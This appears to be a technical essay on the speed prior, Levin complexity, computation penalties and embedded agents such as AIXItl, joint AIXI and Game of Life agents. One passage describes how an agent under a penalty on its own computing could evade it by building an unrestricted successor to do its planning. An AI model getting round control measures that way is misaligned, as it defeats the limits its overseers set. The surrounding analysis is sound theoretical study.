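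A model-speed penalty and the speed prior share a name but apply to different computations. Suppose one weather network uses a billion operations per forecast and another uses a trillion. A model-speed penalty favors the first, however hard the atmosphere is to simulate. The speed prior assigns probabilities to programs that could have produced the weather, and the forecaster's choice of network doesn't affect those probabilities.

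A hypothesis's running time is easy to confuse with the predictor's computing time because a trained network can be both hypothesis and predictor. Someone might treat each candidate network as a hypothesis about where the data come from, give fast networks a higher prior probability, and then forecast with the best one. The network's steps are then the hypothesis's running time and also most of the computation needed to forecast. The two times differ when a predictor mixes many hypotheses, since it has to run all of them, or when the network is only a quick way to guess what some slower process will do.

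The speed prior also differs in that it counts all the steps from the start of a program's run and penalizes each doubling, whereas a penalty on a trained model usually covers the steps for a single input. One commenter on related work proposed penalizing computing time per move for a chess program and per predicted word for a language model.

### Limits on the agent's steps

Computing time can also be limited rather than penalized. Hutter's AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per round. These programs choose actions and are not hypotheses about the environment. Each one proposes an action and estimates the reward it can earn, and AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate among those it can prove do not overestimate their reward. If l is 20 and t is 1,000, running all the candidates takes roughly a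 billion steps per round. A program that uses 999 steps is at no disadvantage to one that uses ten, but a program that needs 1,001 is excluded. Bounded optimality, an idea that Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in the 1990s, instead selects the program that would do best in a given environment among those that a given computer can run. Under this criterion, a slow program is at a disadvantage only if its answers come too late to be useful.

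Economists have made a similar distinction. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes two lines of research on players who can't compute everything. Ariel Rubinstein began the one in which computing lowers a player's payoff, and Abraham Neyman began the one that limits computing, usually by modeling a player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The number of states limits the player's memory. The paper also describes a family of simple automata for a changing world. With enough states, their payoff gets as close as one likes to the best possible, provided the world changes rarely.

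### Information for an observer with limited time

A limit on the observer can also change how much information a string contains. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information relative to an observer who has at most T steps. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to possible data, and draw samples from them, within T steps. Among these they choose the program P with the smallest value of

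|P| + the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using P's probabilities.

The first term, the length of P, is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer. Programs can run for any time up to T without penalty, and programs that need more are not allowed. A larger T never raises the total, so somebody with a faster computer may find less randomness in the same data.

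The steps here are those of the observer's model of the data, whereas Levin complexity counts the steps of the program that generates the data. The 300-bit pseudorandom generator in the earlier example printed a million bits in 10 million steps, so the Levin complexity of its output is at most about 323. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output of such a generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. That observer needs nearly a million bits to encode what the 300-bit program printed.

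They also tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off and change according to a fixed rule involving their two neighbors. Language models had to predict how a random row of 64 cells would look after 48 rounds. The models quickly learned to predict the result with rule 15, improved slowly throughout training with rule 54, and made no progress with rule 30. The three rules take about the same number of steps to run, so a penalty on the environment's running time would hardly distinguish between them, even though they differed greatly in how hard they were for the models to predict.

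Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and count the operations for training as well as for evaluation. A network with N parameters takes about 6N operations for each token (a word or part of a word) in training and 2N for each token it evaluates. With a billion training tokens and 100 million test tokens, training accounts for 97% of the operations. The limit therefore covers most of the computation used to learn one model. It leaves out the trial runs needed to find the best size and settings for that model.

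Rafael Pass applies Levin's formula directly to a language model's thinking. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, measures how much a hint helps a model produce something, such as a proof. Many current language models write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer. Pass lets the model think, looks at each point where it could have stopped, and takes the smallest value of

−log2(probability of producing the proof after t tokens of thinking) + log2(cost of t tokens).

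This value depends on the random course of the model's thinking, so he uses the median. The first term replaces program length, and the second replaces running time.

Suppose that without a hint, the model does best by thinking for 4,096 tokens, after which it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of writing the proof. If computing time is measured simply by the number of tokens, the total is 10 bits for the probability plus 12 bits for the tokens, or 22 bits. With a hint, the model needs only 64 tokens and has a 1 in 16 chance, so the total is 4 + 6 = 10 bits. The hint is therefore worth 12 bits, which means that reproducing the proof without it would typically take 2^12, or about 4,000, times as many tokens.

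The formula looks the same as Levin's, but it now penalizes the model's computation. This is consistent with Levin's definition because the model produces the string. In sequence prediction, the environment produces the string and the predictor only guesses it, so applying the formula to the predictor's computation would measure the time spent guessing the string instead of the time spent producing it.

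### Thinking as an expense

Pass takes his view of what computation is worth from earlier work with Joseph Halpern. In their *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), players choose Turing machines to play for them, and each player's utility depends on the outcome of the game and on the complexity of the machines. Complexity can mean running time, memory, or something else that the modeler chooses. When computation lowers a player's utility, the player can decide that thinking isn't worth it.

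Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with a quiz question. An agent must say whether a number below 2^40 is prime. In one version, a correct answer has a utility of 10, saying "pass" has a utility of 1, and taking more than 2^20 steps subtracts 10. A machine that is always right but always late gets 10 − 10 = 0, so passing is better. If the agent thinks the machine has a two-thirds chance of meeting the deadline, running it has an expected utility of about 6.7, which is better than passing.

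The penalty for being late changes what the agent does, but not how likely the number is to be prime. In the speed prior, by contrast, a long running time makes a hypothesis less probable and doesn't directly affect what anybody gains or loses.

A penalty on thinking can still influence beliefs indirectly, by limiting how much evidence an agent examines. Halpern and colleagues use this effect to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. Suppose an agent must guess a hidden bit, 0 or 1, and each signal matches the bit with probability 0.7. The agent scores 1 for a correct guess and loses 0.03 for each signal it reads. If it has to decide beforehand how many signals to read, its best choice is three. By going with the majority, it is right 78.4% of the time and scores 0.694 on average. Five signals would raise its accuracy to 83.7% but lower its average score to 0.687. The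 agent therefore ignores every signal after the third, even if the penalty for reading each one stays at 0.03.

They also describe information that is valuable only because it saves computing. In their example, a secret worth $1 million is in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits tells the agent nothing about the secret, so the standard calculation of the value of information gives zero. But knowing those digits reduces the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million.

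When there are several players, each one's utility may also depend on how much the others compute, so a player could gain by making an opponent think longer. A player may also change plans partway through. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) considers an agent that plans a long computation, then learns enough along the way to see that the rest is unnecessary. An environment program in the speed prior has no such choice, because its running time is determined by what it does and stopping early brings it no utility.

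Some people have proposed using a penalty of this kind to make AI systems less relentless in pursuing a goal. A reader of one such proposal objected that the agent might build a copy of itself without the restriction. A penalty on the agent's own computation gives it no reason to limit its successor's. Suppose a plan takes 500 million steps to work out and designing the successor takes 20 million. If the penalty is one unit per million steps, the agent can reduce its penalty from 500 to 20 by designing the successor and leaving the planning to it.

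The proposal's writer replied that it was meant to address such loopholes, because even a crude penalty on computing might make the agent search less hard for ways around its instructions, including ways around the penalty. That may be true if finding the loophole takes a lot of thought, but not if the loophole is obvious. Designers could extend the penalty to the successor's steps, but they would then have to decide which computations in the world count as the agent's thinking, including whether to count those done by a pocket calculator or by a mathematician the agent hires.

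The speed prior gives an agent no such reason to delegate, since in the dualist set-up it never charged for the agent's thinking in the first place. The table compares it with the four other kinds of rule:

| Rule | Whose steps it counts | What a higher count reduces | Who could change the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed prior | The environment program's | The program's probability | Nobody, for a given program and reference machine |
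| Penalty on world-models | The world-model's, including the thinking of any beings it simulates (BoMAI now counts memory instead) | The world-model's probability | Nobody, though the designer decides how severe the penalty is |
| Model-speed penalty | The trained model's | Its training score | Engineers or the training process, by producing a faster model |
| Fixed limit, as in AIXItl or epiplexity | The agent's or observer's | The set of allowed programs, once the count passes the limit | Whoever writes a faster program |
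| Costly thinking | The agent's | Its utility | The agent, by thinking less or delegating |

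## When the environment carries out the agent's thinking

In the dualist set-up, an environment program never has to work out what the agent will do. But real agents are embedded in their environment, which carries out their computing. A person's brain and a robot's processor obey the same physics as the rest of the room, so a program that computes everything in the room also computes their thinking. The speed prior still divides a program's weight by the total number of steps it takes. How many of those steps go into the agent's thinking depends on what the program receives as input and what it has to print.

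### Free actions and computed actions

In 2003, Schmidhuber described a dualist agent called AIS, which is AIXI with the speed prior in place of the Solomonoff prior M. Its environment programs get the agent's actions as input, so their weights don't depend on how long the agent took to choose them.

Wyeth and Hutter compare the usual dualist mixture with one in which a single program prints the whole interaction: the first action, the first percept, the second action, and so on. This program produces the actions itself instead of receiving them as input. They call the agent that predicts this way joint AIXI. Their joint mixture weights programs by length and ignores running time. The results below for a joint speed prior follow from the definitions and do not come from their paper.

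In a joint speed prior, t(p, x) includes the steps that p takes to produce the actions, but p doesn't have to produce them the way the agent did. Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons in each of 20 rounds and thinks for 2^100 steps altogether. Repeating all this thinking can add as much as 100 bits to a joint program's Levin cost. Another joint program reads the 20 choices from the input tape and prints them, which adds 20 bits of length and very little running time. Under S_Kt, the agent's thinking therefore can't add much more than 20 bits to the lowest Levin cost, no matter how long it took. Under S_Fast, which counts length twice, the limit is about 40 bits.

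Copying takes more bits as the number of actions grows. Suppose a chess program has 5,000 bits of code, plays 40 moves per game and searches for a billion steps before each move. Picking one of 32 legal moves takes 5 bits, so copying the moves of one game takes 200 bits. Running the chess program instead would take far more bits, with 5,000 for the code and about 35 for the 40 billion steps. After 1,000 games, copying takes 200,000 bits, while running the program takes 5,000 plus about 45. The best joint program now repeats the agent's thinking, and the time this takes accounts for less than 1% of the total bits.

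A faster way of finding the same moves might not help. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) discusses how the products of earlier work can replace later calculation. For example, a neural network trained on the values that a chess engine's search gives to moves can play strongly without searching. If such a network reproduced the chess program's moves exactly in a thousandth of the steps, the shorter running time would offset only 10 bits of program length, but the network would probably add millions. The speed prior favors the method with the best combination of length and time, which may well be a short, slow one.

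A joint program can also save steps when the agent and the environment do the same calculation. Suppose a forecaster's action is a prediction of tomorrow's temperature, and the percept is the actual temperature. If the predictions are always exact, the program can compute each temperature once and print it twice, so the forecaster's work adds almost nothing to the running time. Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that treats the agent and the environment as independent, with a separate program for each. A speed prior that added the running times of the two programs would count the temperature calculation twice.

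The joint version doesn't penalize the agent for thinking either. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI needs the probability of each percept given that action. This is the probability of the history through the percept, divided by the probability of the history through the action. The steps needed to compute the action lower both probabilities. An action that takes long to compute is therefore less probable beforehand, but the agent's reward for taking it is not reduced.

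### A world of a million cells

Suppose the environment is a cellular automaton with a million cells in a square grid, and each cell's next state depends on its own state and its neighbors' states. A program that simulates a billion ticks by updating every cell at every tick makes 10^6 × 10^9 = 10^15 updates. If each update is one step, the running time adds about 50 bits to the program's Levin cost.

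Suppose 10,000 of the cells form an agent. The program updates these cells by the same rule as all the others, so it takes 10^15 steps whether the agent spends the billion ticks working on a proof or does nothing. It would take the same number of steps if the cells held random patterns instead of an agent.

*Efficient Induction* proposes a general form of hypothesis with this property. Each hypothesis consists of an initial state and a fixed logical circuit that computes the next observation and the next state at every tick. The number of steps depends on the size of the circuit and the number of ticks, but not on what the bits of the state represent.

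Thinking adds to the running time only if it delays an observation. Suppose the data record only the flashes of a lamp, which the agent triggers by pressing a button. If the agent waits 1,000 ticks before pressing it, whether or not it spends them thinking, the program has to update the whole grid another 1,000 times before it can print the flash. That takes a billion steps, which lowers the program's weight by about one part in a million if the world is already a billion ticks old.

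There are faster ways to run some automata. Sunehag mentions Gosper's Hashlife algorithm for the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. Hashlife stores blocks of cells together with the later states of their centers. When a block recurs, the algorithm looks up the result instead of updating the cells again. An empty grid consists of the same block over and over, so Hashlife can run it in far fewer than 10^15 steps. It saves less on a grid with an agent whose thoughts keep producing new patterns, so that grid does take longer to compute than an empty one.

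Whether Hashlife helps depends on what the program has to print. In Schmidhuber's theory of the universe, the data are every state in the universe's history, in order. A machine that prints one bit per step needs at least 10^15 steps to print the states of a million cells at each of a billion ticks, even if every cell is blank. For an agent like AIXI, the data are only what the agent observes, so the program could take many more shortcuts.

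### Programs that compute only what the agent sees

A program that prints only the agent's observations can leave out distant cells that never affect them. It can also leave out some of the agent's thinking, such as a forgotten daydream that changes nothing the agent later sees. But if the agent does a sum, writes down the answer and reads it the next day, the program has to get the answer from somewhere. A joint program also has to get the result of any thinking that determines where the agent looks. A program in the dualist set-up doesn't, because it receives the agent's movements as input.

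The speed prior favors a shortcut program that computes only what the agent sees over a full simulation of the grid if the time saved outweighs the extra code. If the shortcut program has to update only 10,000 cells per tick, it takes 10^13 steps instead of 10^15, which saves a little under 7 bits. The full simulation therefore has more weight under S_Kt if the shortcut program is at least 7 bits longer, and under S_Fast if it is at least 4 bits longer. Most computers use more than 7 bits to store a single letter, and the extra code has to specify which cells to leave out and what to put in their place.

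The speed prior only weakly prefers worlds that contain nothing but the agent and its surroundings. A grid with a thousand times as many cells adds only about 10 bits to the penalty. The preference matters more when running times differ enormously. If a full history of the universe takes 2^400 steps and a shortcut takes 2^100, the shortcut's penalty is 300 bits smaller.

Even 300 bits may not be enough. A full simulation can start from simple laws and a simple initial state, and the agent's surroundings then develop without further description. A program that starts with the agent in its room has to describe the room, and a single photograph can take millions of bits. A stronger competitor would start from the same laws but compute distant objects in less detail, as many video games do. The extra code for this might be short.

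According to Schmidhuber, the fastest way of computing an observer essentially determines which copies of that observer are most likely. He reasons that FAST runs many universes, some of which contain identical observers with identical experiences so far. But the prior also depends on program length, so a slower universe can contain the most likely copy if its program is short enough.

### Waiting for the result of a long calculation

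Suppose the agent builds a computer out of 100,000 cells and starts a calculation that takes 100 million ticks to answer a yes-or-no question. The agent uses the speed prior to predict which answer the computer will display.

In the full simulation, another 100 million ticks take 10^14 steps, which increases the running time by 10% whether the computer is on or off. A program could save time by printing an invented answer instead of updating the computer's cells, but this would save less than 1% of the steps, or about a hundredth of a bit. The code for skipping the calculation would add more than that to the program's length, so the speed prior favors programs in which the computer does the calculation.

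The shortcut program has a smaller advantage here. The program that does the real calculation has taken 10^13 steps so far, and updating the computer's cells during the calculation takes another 10^13, which nearly doubles its running time and adds almost one bit to its penalty. If the code for skipping the calculation takes 5 bits, the shortcut programs, which invent the answers, have about 6% of the weight. The real calculation would have an even larger share if the reference machine could do it in fewer steps, without simulating the computer's cells.

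A computer made of cells can't do more work than the grid it belongs to. A calculation can therefore add many bits to the full simulation's time penalty only if it takes much longer than the age of the world. A large quantum computer is different, because even a short calculation on it may take exponentially many steps to simulate classically.

Suppose the world is a billion ticks old and the calculation will take another 1,023 billion. By the end, the full simulation will have taken 1,024 times as many steps as it has so far, which means a penalty of 10 bits. A rival program stops updating the grid, prints a blank screen for the whole wait and then prints an invented answer, all of which takes very few extra steps. If the extra code again takes 5 bits, the programs with invented answers together outweigh the full simulation by 32 to 1. Half of them happen to print the right answer. So, provided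 that any answer arrives, S_Kt gives the right one a probability of only about 52%, while M, which ignores running time, gives it about 98%.

These are the exact probabilities under the two priors, so the uncertainty under the speed prior has nothing to do with the agent's ability to work out the answer.

### How long the universe lasts

The world may also end before an answer arrives. Under the speed prior, a program loses weight as it keeps running, even if all its predictions are right. If the only program that fits the data prints the history x in t steps and a longer history xy in 1,024t steps, then S_Kt(xy)/S_Kt(x) is 1/1,024. As with M, one can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends.

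Schmidhuber's bound on the age of our universe follows the same pattern. The chance that the universe reaches 2^n times its present age is at most 2^-n. The universe is about 14 billion years old, so it would have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting about 14 trillion years, and an infinite future has probability zero. He derived the bound from the phases of FAST. Each phase has half the weight of the one before, so the chance that our history continues into the next phase is at most one half.

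Schmidhuber noted that although the next phase of FAST has twice as many steps, the universe doesn't necessarily get twice as old. Suppose the total number of steps grows with the square of the universe's age, perhaps because the universe expands and its later states take longer to compute. Doubling its age then takes four times as many steps, so the chance of reaching that age is at most one quarter. The original bound still holds, but it is higher than necessary.

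Schmidhuber thought it reasonable to guess that our universe is among the fastest, with a constant number of output bits per unit of computing time. Simple processors that each interact with a few neighbors might be able to compute it. But he noted that some of the fastest universes have states that grow and take more and more time to compute.

The bound can fail if the early states were much harder to compute than the later ones. Suppose the first second of the universe took 10^30 steps to compute and every year since has taken 10^15. All the years so far have added only about 1.4 × 10^25 steps. Lasting a thousand times longer would increase the total by about 1.4%, so the speed prior would give almost no reason to expect an early end. Schmidhuber mentions this exception, and he acknowledges that his prediction differs from those of mainstream physics and that nobody can verify it.

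The bound also depends on an interpretation. A predictor that uses Solomonoff normalization always predicts another bit, so the bound no longer applies. Running times still affect which bit it predicts.

Even if we accept the bound, it doesn't penalize an agent for thinking. Suppose the universe's chance of surviving to a given age is inversely proportional to that age. The chance that it ends within the next year is then about 1 in 14 billion. An agent runs this risk whether it spends the year thinking or asleep. The bound affects which histories are likely, but it doesn't reduce the agent's reward. It might give the agent a very slight reason to hurry, as any other risk of the world ending would.

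One possible exception is a program that runs the universe with a method like Hashlife, which takes more steps for busy regions than for quiet ones. A fixed number of steps would then cover fewer ticks if the agent thought more. But everything else in the universe would use steps too, and a thunderstorm might use far more than a thought.

### Moving the agent into the environment

The speed prior is a rule for weighing environments, but it doesn't determine how much computing an embedded agent can do. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) approaches that question by defining the best possible agent in three steps, each of which moves more of the agent into the environment.

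Orseau and Ring begin with a dualist agent that has an explicit time limit. An actual AIXI would compute forever and never act, so they combine Russell's bounded optimality with the measure on which AIXI scores highest, average reward over all computable environments. In each round, the agent gets a fixed number of steps and a fixed number of bits for its code and memory. If it doesn't finish in time, the environment receives a default action. The agent also outputs the code it will use in the next round, so it can rewrite itself to become more efficient. Its computer is still outside the environment, and whoever sets up the problem chooses the limits.

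Next, they define a space-embedded agent, whose code and memory are stored in the environment. The environment can read and change both. In each round the agent proposes its next code, but the environment determines what that code will be. The agent could therefore lose its memories, or people could upgrade it.

A space-embedded agent's thinking still takes no time in its world. An infinitely powerful device outside the environment runs the agent's code and returns the full result immediately, and Orseau and Ring set aside the limits on time and memory. An agent that thinks for 2^1000 steps can therefore respond as promptly as one that thinks for ten. But a space-embedded agent is vulnerable in a new way. For any agent, there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and every other agent the full reward, so no agent can do as well as every other in all environments.

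Finally, they have the environment itself compute the agent, which is a stronger requirement than running both on the same reference machine. They call the result a space-time-embedded agent. The definition no longer includes a time limit because the environment determines how much computing the agent can do. The agent may also be able to improve the physical device it runs on, which an agent computed outside the environment cannot do.

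The only remaining limit is on the length of the agent's initial code. Without it, the best initial agent might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring compare this limit to the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. It applies only at the start, and the agent can grow afterwards if the environment allows it.

The final definition is short. If h is the history so far and s is a possible next state of the agent, the value of h is

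V(h) = the sum over all s of ρ(s | h) × [γ × u(hs) + V(hs)],

where ρ(s | h) is the probability that the environment produces s, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γ is the weight given to that moment. The best agent is the initial code with the highest value. Actions and percepts have no separate terms, and neither does the number of steps the agent takes.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with an agent in the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. The utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come from outside and destroy the heart.

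Suppose a glider in the Game of Life is 400 cells away from an agent along a diagonal. Gliders move one cell diagonally every four ticks, so it will arrive in 1,600 ticks. The agent can survive if it works out how to avoid the glider in 1,000 ticks, but it will be hit if it needs 2,000. Slow thinking is a disadvantage here because the world keeps changing while the agent thinks, even if nobody subtracts a penalty for computing time from the agent's utility.

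Orseau and Ring suggest that ρ be a universal distribution that also takes account of what people already know about the world. It doesn't have to penalize running time, but one could use a speed prior instead, an option they don't discuss. The environment program's running time would then include the agent's thinking, just as it includes the movement of the gliders. If the program updates every cell at every tick, the slow agent's 2,000 ticks take the same number of steps as any other 2,000 ticks.

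Orseau and Ring argue that, because the environment computes the agent, genuine choice belongs only to whatever sets the agent's initial code, such as its programmers. The programmers can choose to build an agent that thinks quickly, but they are also part of the environment, so the same argument applies to them.

Wyeth and Hutter are skeptical of the fullest version, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. They grant that it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. The criticism seems fair, since the same formula assigns a value to any initial pattern of cells, including one that does nothing. Orseau and Ring concede that reasoning about the agent's actions becomes less explicit, and that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or vanish once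 the two interact.

The agent's running time also becomes hard to define when the boundary between agent and environment vanishes. We can count all the updates in the grid, but we can't tell how many are the agent's without knowing which cells belong to it.

### An agent with a boundary

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) define an embedded agent that does have a boundary. Their environment must be able to simulate any algorithm, and every part of it must follow the same local rule. The Game of Life satisfies both conditions. An agent is an automaton in a finite part of this environment, with input cells, output cells and an internal state. One rule determines its output and another updates its internal state, and the environment carries out both through its ordinary transitions.

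They prove that if the input cells are the only outside cells that can affect the agent's internal state over a given number of ticks, the agent is equivalent to one in an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. It has a memory, receives observations that reveal only part of the environment, and responds with actions. The dualist model then accurately describes the interaction, even though the environment computes both sides.

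A boundary around the agent lets us count its share of the computing. An agent made of 10,000 cells that takes 100 ticks to respond uses a million cell updates. In the grid of a million cells, it accounts for 1% of the updates at every tick, whether it is busy or idle.

The local rule also limits how fast the agent can think. A cell in the Game of Life depends only on its own state and its eight neighbors' states one tick earlier, so information travels at most one cell per tick. If an agent is 100 cells wide, a signal from its edge takes at least about 50 ticks to reach the middle, whatever the agent's design.

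Lewandowski and colleagues focus on memory and computing capacity instead of the number of steps. They prove that the size of the agent's internal state limits its capacity, so there are always some sequences of inputs and outputs it can't realize. Earlier work on agents that keep learning often set such limits by hand. Here the limit exists because the agent is a finite part of a larger world, and it remains however large the agent gets.

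They propose a goal for such an agent, called interactivity. It is the length of the shortest program for the agent's future behavior, minus the length of the shortest program for that behavior when the past behavior is available as input. An agent scores highly if its future behavior is complex but predictable from its past behavior. The environment is the reference machine for these programs. Interactivity depends only on the programs' length, so unlike Levin complexity, it doesn't penalize programs that take a long time to run.

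Interactivity is generally impossible to compute, so the experiments used an approximation based on prediction errors. A neural network chose actions, observed only those actions, and tried to make them predictable to a second network that kept learning but not to a frozen copy of that second network. Deep networks with only linear layers sustained their interactivity, while deep nonlinear networks failed to. Adding layers to the linear networks increased their interactivity considerably, but widening the layers helped only a little. The experiments show that capacity matters for this goal, but they don't test what happens when an environment has to compute its own agent, because the networks weren't running inside a cellular automaton.

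## Predicting a world that contains the predictor

An environment that runs a predictor can also make the next observation depend on the prediction. Filan and colleagues use a sequence of this kind to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm closely approximates either speed prior. One can read the sequence as a world that contains a predictor, though they don't describe it that way.

### The contrary sequence

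Suppose an algorithm approximates S_Kt to within 1% on every string and takes at most n³ steps on a string of n bits. After seeing data x, a predictor uses the algorithm to estimate the probabilities of x0 and x1, and guesses the next bit with the higher estimate. If the estimates are equal, it guesses 0.

The following procedure generates a sequence that this predictor always gets wrong:

1. Run the algorithm on the sequence so far followed by a 0, and again on the sequence so far followed by a 1.
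2. Append whichever bit came out less probable, or a 1 if there is a tie.
3. Go back to step 1.

To generate n bits, the procedure runs the algorithm 2n times, for at most n³ steps each time, which is at most 2n⁴ steps in total, plus some bookkeeping. A program can therefore print the sequence in polynomial time, so the loss bound for S_Kt applies and the number of mistakes should grow at most like log n. If the approximation to S_Kt has an error of 1%, the limit rises by only about 0.02 mistakes.

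If the whole program is 500 bits long, including the approximation algorithm, the numbers are as follows:

| Bits printed | Mistakes the bound allows | Mistakes the predictor makes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 731 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 805 | 1,000,000 |

By the thousandth bit, the predictor has made more mistakes than the bound allows, so the algorithm can't exist. A different polynomial or a longer program only changes how many bits it takes to reach the contradiction.

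Filan and colleagues add up how far S_Fast's predicted probability of each correct bit falls short of 1. This total grows at most like log n on a deterministic sequence that a program prints in polynomial time. It grows in proportion to n on the contrary sequence, because each bit gets a probability of about one half or less. As printed, the last step of their proof works only if the permitted error is below 50%.

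Comparing probabilities directly, as in the proof that no algorithm computes M, avoids this restriction and covers both priors. If the approximation is within 1%, the speed prior itself gives each bit of the contrary sequence a probability of at most 0.505, so the first 2,000 bits have a probability of at most 2^-1971. But the 500-bit program that prints them has a weight of about 2^-1045 under S_Fast, and more under S_Kt, and the total probability can't be smaller than that weight. The permitted error must still be below 100%, because an algorithm that always outputs zero is off by exactly 100% and takes almost no time.

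S_Fast is quick to approximate on data that a program prints in polynomial time. The proof is consistent with this, since it implies that the contrary sequence for a good approximation takes more than polynomial time to print.

### When the environment runs the predictor

Suppose a room contains a lamp and a computer that forecasts every minute whether the lamp will be on in the next minute. A switch then sets the lamp to the opposite of the forecast. An environment program for this room has to compute the forecast itself before it can print the next observation. The steps this takes count toward t(p, x), so here the speed prior does penalize the hypothesis for the predictor's computing.

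The penalty is enormous if the computer approximates S_Kt by running FAST until little is missing. After ten observations, the true program's running time may add about 1,000 bits to its Levin cost, while including a copy of the observations makes a program only about ten bits longer. The copying programs therefore have nearly all the weight. As a result, the speed prior assigns about equal probability to the lamp's two possible states in the next minute, as it would for a coin toss, although a short program determines everything the lamp does.

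M doesn't penalize programs for running time, so it would learn how the lamp behaves. If the room's program is 500 bits long, a predictor using M would make at most about 700 mistakes, however long the forecasts take to compute. But M would also fail to predict a lamp that contradicted M's own forecasts. Filan and colleagues point out that M and the speed priors share this limitation, because each predicts every sequence in some class of computable sequences and so cannot belong to that class itself.

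A world can contain the predictor without causing this trouble. If the computer forecasts the temperature outside, the temperature doesn't depend on the forecast, and a program can print the readings without simulating the computer. Even observations that depend on every forecast needn't cause trouble. If somebody rewires the switch so that the lamp does what the computer predicts, all the forecasts come true.

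An environment that contradicts the predictor only occasionally causes a limited number of mistakes. Suppose the lamp contradicts the forecast only at noon and follows a simple timetable for the rest of the day. A fast program can implement the timetable and read the lamp's state at noon from the input tape, which takes one extra bit per day. If the timetable takes 200 bits and the program runs for 10 steps per minute, a predictor using S_Kt makes at most about 800 mistakes in the 525,600 minutes of a year. This bound holds even though the slow, complete program for the room has almost no weight.

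### Running every universe from inside one

Schmidhuber remarked that an observer who runs FAST inside a computed universe may lose only a constant factor in speed. Suppose the Great Programmer's computer takes 10 steps to compute each tick of the observer's universe, and she builds a machine that performs one step every 1,000 ticks. Each step of her machine then takes 10,000 steps of the Great Programmer's computer. If she runs FAST on her machine, it produces histories 10,000 times more slowly, but this factor doesn't grow as the histories get longer. An observer in one of her simulated universes could do the same, losing another constant factor in speed. Schmidhuber concluded that the Great Programmer would not be superior to certain programmers nested inside his universes.

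If the computing time of the observer's universe grows with the square of its age rather than in proportion to it, her simulations fall further and further behind. Her machine also needs more and more storage, which a universe with a fixed number of cells can't provide.

The remark is consistent with the proof about the contrary sequence. Even if she can run every universe almost as fast as the Great Programmer can, that does not mean she can predict her own, because FAST prints her history among a vast number of others without marking it. Schmidhuber's extreme example is Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually halts. The time needed to compute the first n bits of Ω grows faster than any computable function. FAST prints those bits within about n × 2^n steps, because by then it has printed every string of n bits, but there is no fast way to identify them among the outputs.

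An observer who has seen ten bits is in a similar position. Both possible eleven-bit histories appear after roughly 11 × 2^11 steps, or 22,500. To make a forecast, she has to compare the total weights of the programs that print each one. With the method described earlier, approximating S_Kt for even ten bits may take so many steps that the number has 309 digits. FAST produces each history within a constant factor of the time that history's fastest program needs, but this doesn't make the weights easier to add up.

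The constant factor can also be very large. Schmidhuber estimates that FAST may take about 2^(|p|+1) times as long to compute a universe's history as that universe's own program p takes. For a 300-bit program, the factor is 2^301. It is constant because it doesn't depend on how much of the history is computed.

An observer who knew the right program wouldn't have to search for it, but she still couldn't see the future by running it in full. Her simulation is 10,000 times slower than the universe it simulates, so after a year it has covered about 53 minutes. She would need a shortcut that leaves out most of the universe, as a weather forecast does. No shortcut would let her correctly announce the state of a lamp that is wired to do the opposite of whatever she announces.

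### Hypotheses that are missing

The guarantees for M and the speed priors require that the true source, or something close to it, has enough weight in the sum. Economists call this a grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why this condition is hard to meet when predictors predict each other. Suppose two players each keep a list of strategies the other might use, predict from that list, and choose the best reply. Player 1's best reply may be missing from player 2's list. Adding it changes player 2's predictions and perhaps her best reply, which may then be missing from player 1's list. Adding that reply to player 1's list can change player 1's best reply again. The lists have to be rich enough from the start to contain the best replies of players who use them.

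M covers only sources that a program can compute or approximate from below. M's own predictions are harder to compute than that, so M lacks a grain of truth in any world that contains a predictor using M. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) called it "a pretty fundamental flaw" that the environments can't contain systems as powerful as the predictor, since the real world does contain such systems.

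The problem is different with a speed prior. Both speed priors are computable, so the sum includes the program for the room with the contrary lamp. That program is short and never makes a wrong prediction, but it takes so long to run that it has too little weight to influence the forecast.

A predictor that stops FAST early leaves this program out entirely. Thirty phases take about 62 billion steps, but no single program gets more than about half a billion of them in any phase. A program that repeated even one such forecast step by step would need all 62 billion, so it would run out of steps before producing a result. Running more phases doesn't help, because the predictor's total always exceeds the largest share any program gets.

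### Learning that the world copies the action

Joint AIXI, which uses one mixture weighted by program length to predict both its actions and its percepts, also lacks a grain of truth, because its way of choosing actions is harder to compute than any source in the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything useful about these actions, so they studied the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

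Wyeth and Hutter use the environment in which each percept is a copy of the action just taken. A person would notice this after a few rounds. But they prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that the joint mixture gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. In AIXI's usual, dualist mixture, this probability can't fall below a fixed positive number, because one of the environment programs copies its input.

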